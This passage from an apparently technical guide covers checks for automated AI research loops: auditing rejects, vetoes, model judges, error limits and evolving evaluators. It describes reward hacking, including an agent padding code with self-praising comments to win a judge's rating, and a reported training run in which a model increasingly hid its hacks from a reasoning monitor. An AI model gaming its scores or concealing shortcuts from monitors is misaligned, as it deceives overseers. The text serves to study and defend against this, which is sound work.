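The procedure loses six of the 21 real improvements. A good change can fail a single run because of an unlucky seed, or because its benefit appears only after longer training. Requiring a strict margin over repeated runs excludes small gains. A held-out set may contain too few examples of the case that a change improves. People may reject unfamiliar code, or code they believe an AI wrote, which is one reason to hide who or what wrote it.

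To find such losses, the team can send a random sample of each stage's rejects through the remaining stages as if they had passed. Each sampled change should compete against the version that was the incumbent when it was proposed, so the team has to save old versions.

The first stage rejected 640 candidates. Running 40 of them three more times would take ten hours at autoresearch's speed. If none of the 40 turned out to be a real improvement, real improvements could still make up as much as 7% of the rejects, or about 46 changes. In the example, this stage lost only one good change, and a sample of 40 would include it about 6% of the time. An audit of this size can reveal a badly broken filter, such as a test that fails every program with a renamed function, but it would usually miss a good change that was only occasionally rejected.

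Audits of the later stages are more informative because those stages reject fewer candidates. Retesting ten of the 35 candidates that failed the repeated runs gives a 65% chance of including at least one of the three good ones. The team can re-examine all five that failed the held-out check and ask a second reviewer to read the four that the first reviewer turned down.

A rejected change may also have produced something worth saving. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes agents that modify their own harness, the code that surrounds the language model. If a modified harness fails the acceptance test but has produced an unusually good software patch, the system keeps the patch and queues the harness for another try, up to a fixed limit.

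### Vetoes, sums and diagnosis

All the mechanical checks in the example are vetoes, which work like hard limits in a score. Tayebati and colleagues provide evidence for using vetoes. When their agent fails, it writes a rule to prevent the failure. The system then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two that had gone well on some measures, with the rule in force. It accepts the rule if the target measure improves by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure drops by that much in any session.

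The system rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the original failure but made something else worse, so a loop that checked only the original failure would have accepted them.

Some of those 211 rules may have been harmless, because agents behave slightly differently each time and a small drop can be due to chance. This problem gets worse with each added check that can veto a rule. If a harmless rule is checked on ten measurements, each with a 10% chance of an unlucky drop, it is rejected 65% of the time. Still, agents with the system completed more of their tasks than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only two.

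With a weighted sum, an agent can raise its total by getting a better rating from the judge without improving the code. Suppose the total is 70% test score and 30% a judge's rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent adds comments praising its own code, and the rating rises from 0.6 to 0.8. That adds 0.06 to the total, as much as a gain of about 0.09 in the test score would. If comments are easier to write than faster or more accurate code, the loop will tend to accumulate comments.

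Once the rating is part of the score, the agent can learn to exploit it like any other proxy, as models did in the rubric experiments. The incentive is strongest when the rating is added to the other scores, because every small increase helps a candidate win. With a veto, the agent gains nothing from raising the rating above the passing mark, but it can still learn how to pass. Hiding the verdicts from the agent prevents that learning, although the loop will still select any candidates that the judge happens to approve by mistake.

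A purely diagnostic judge writes notes for a person but has no vote on which changes to keep. The person can check its claims, such as that a program contains stored answers. This takes human time, and some pressure to satisfy the judge returns if people start approving whatever it rates highly or copy its criticisms into the agent's instructions. A team could reasonably make an exception for narrow facts that a script can confirm, such as an edit to the scoring code, and reject those changes automatically.

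### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read it for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking by coding agents when it could read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs. Written reasoning is therefore valuable evidence for a diagnostic judge.

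Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the training run, language about hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*; quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

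If those signs roughly track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, language about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such language. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because the reported comparison covers only the language, and hacking can increase during training for other reasons. The evidence also comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* says earlier findings are inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning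 makes reasoning harder to monitor.

At the start of the run, 11.2% of the hacks were already silent, and a judge relying on the reasoning alone would have missed them. So the result also doesn't show that a check outside the training signal is reliable. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, a narrower conclusion that the evidence supports.

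A research loop puts less pressure on a judge than this, because it usually selects changes without retraining the agent. But the agent can still adapt to the judge if it reads past verdicts. Keeping verdicts out of both the score and the agent's logs is an easy precaution that keeps the judge useful for finding what the score doesn't capture.

### Limiting mistakes over a whole run

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate separately. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run instead. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data, and make the test stricter each time the loop uses it. If δ is the acceptable chance of making even one false acceptance, the *k*th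 test may accept a useless change with probability at most:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These probabilities add up to no more than δ, however long the run lasts. With δ at 5%, the first test allows a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. If the loop in the worked example tested its 60 apparent winners this way, the last test would allow a chance of about 1 in 73,000. A team that knows the number of tests in advance can divide the 5% evenly, which allows each of the 60 tests a 1 in 1,200 chance of error.

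Wu and colleagues tried the method on software for numerical integration, where they could work out the true quality of every setting. In 2,000 simulated runs, a loop that relied on a quick first test accepted at least one useless or harmful change 76.5% of the time. With the stricter confirmation tests, the loop never did. Its final setting also solved slightly more problems (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations.

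An ordinary 5% limit on each confirmation test did just as well with fewer evaluations, so the gain came from confirming the winners, not from the shrinking limit. When the researchers required more accurate answers from the software, the quick test made no mistakes, so confirmation tripled the number of evaluations without preventing any. In further simulations with artificial data, the shrinking limit cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but the final results were worse because the loop rejected useful changes to avoid mistakes that almost always had no effect.

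A limit on the whole run therefore makes most sense when a single false acceptance would be very harmful. ZayxShawn similarly advises against using PACE when real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless change. In one test, PACE captured only 0.14 of an available gain of 0.18.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds a fixed limit on an agent's capacity, which is roughly the range of patterns it could fit. A change must beat the current version by a margin on validation data, and the new version must stay below the capacity limit. Without that limit, an agent that keeps modifying itself could become flexible enough to fit almost any data, and a good score on a finite sample would no longer guarantee good results on new examples.

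### Changing the metric during a run

A team sometimes discovers a flaw in its metric partway through its work, as Amazon's did between runs when its book clusters became too small. The agent can report a flaw and suggest a repair, but someone outside the loop should decide whether to make it. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that candidates can't modify. They also require a separate justification for any change to the metric, because evidence gathered under the old metric doesn't carry over to the new one. AIDE²'s private grade lacked this protection, because code the loop controlled could change how the scoring ran.

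The log should number each version of the metric and record who changed it, when, why and which candidate exposed the flaw. Ideally, the team settles on the new metric before seeing how it reorders the candidates. Otherwise, someone could choose the version that favours the result they want.

The team then rescores the original version, the incumbent and some of the versions in between. The scores here are invented:

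| Version | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Accepted halfway through | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Incumbent | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Without the rescoring, the log would show a drop from 0.82 to 0.65 on the day of the change, although the incumbent had not changed. The new scores show that the incumbent is better than the original but worse than the version from halfway through, so the loop should go back to that version. If rerunning old candidates would take too much time or compute, the team can often score their saved outputs.

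### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Some researchers let the evaluator change as part of the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into epochs. Within each epoch, one fixed model judge scores every agent while the system develops candidate judges and tests them on held-out examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. If a candidate does better than the current judge on those examples, it replaces that judge at the end of the epoch. The system then erases every score that depended on the old judge but keeps the rest, including the results of ordinary software tests.

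Rescoring old candidates after each change of judge could take many evaluations, so the epochs get longer as the run goes on. If each change comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, all the rescoring together takes at most twice as many evaluations as the run itself.

The best evidence for this approach comes from programming, where fixed tests can check the result. On the benchmark DeepSWE, the system added a code reviewer that improved during the run. The system's best coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search that relied on the fixed tests alone. This supports adding an improving reviewer, but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reviewer's improvement and how much from having a reviewer at all.

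The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. For AI-written research papers, the average acceptance rate across four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, and the strictest reviewer's rate rose from 1% to 5%. However, one of the four reviewers came from the same system, and no people read the papers. For mathematical proofs, the evolved agent scored 4.03 out of 7 when the researchers left out their own grader, close to the 4.08 scored by a human-designed method.

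Changing the judge can also correct a known bias. An earlier reviewer had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each group. However, equal rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good, and the successors were rewarded for rejecting any AI-written paper in the collection, whatever its quality.

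Evolving the evaluator makes most sense when the current one is visibly failing, either because nearly every candidate gets full marks or because agents have learned its weaknesses. The main objection is that the evaluator and the agent could drift together, each reinforcing the other's mistakes. *VeriEvolve* (2026) surveys several systems that evolve their evaluators and reports that all of them still test new evaluators against something external, such as a benchmark, a proof checker or human judgement. These systems therefore still depend on a trusted standard but use it less often. That helps if the standard is a small set of human labels, although frequent selection against those labels can overfit to them too.

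### Matching the checks to the risk

How many checks a change needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If *G* is the benefit of accepting a good change and *H* the harm from accepting a bad one, accepting is worthwhile on average when the probability *p* that the change is good satisfies:

$$p > \frac{H}{G + H}$$

If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, *p* has to exceed 50%. In the worked example, 68% of candidates are real improvements after the repeated runs, so the team could stop there. If a bad change does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is 75%, and the team also needs the held-out check. At nine times the harm, the threshold is 90%, and only changes that a person has approved meet it. An extra check can be worthwhile even above the threshold if the harm it prevents outweighs the effort of running it.

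Slow experiments change the order of the checks as well as their number. Amazon's book recommendation experiments took 9 to 19 hours each, so the 180 extra runs in the worked example would take at least 67 days if the team ran them one after another. A team with experiments this slow should have a model judge or a person screen the ideas first, and repeat only the few best runs. When a test takes seconds, repeats take little time and human review becomes the bottleneck, so the team can require a larger gain or more repeats before sending a change to a reviewer.

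Mistakes do less harm when they are easy to reverse. Tayebati and colleagues store accepted rules as plain text alongside the evidence for each, and don't change the model's weights, so people can inspect a bad rule and remove it. However, Wu and colleagues point out that restoring a saved model doesn't recover the computing already used, or the improvements the loop might have produced on a different path.

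If the team can spot and undo bad changes quickly, a person can review a sample of changes after the loop has accepted them. Reading five of the worked example's last 20 changes would take 1 hour and 40 minutes and would catch, on average, one of the four bad ones. That may be acceptable for prompts on an internal test system, but for code that deletes customer records or handles encryption keys, a person should approve every change before it takes effect.
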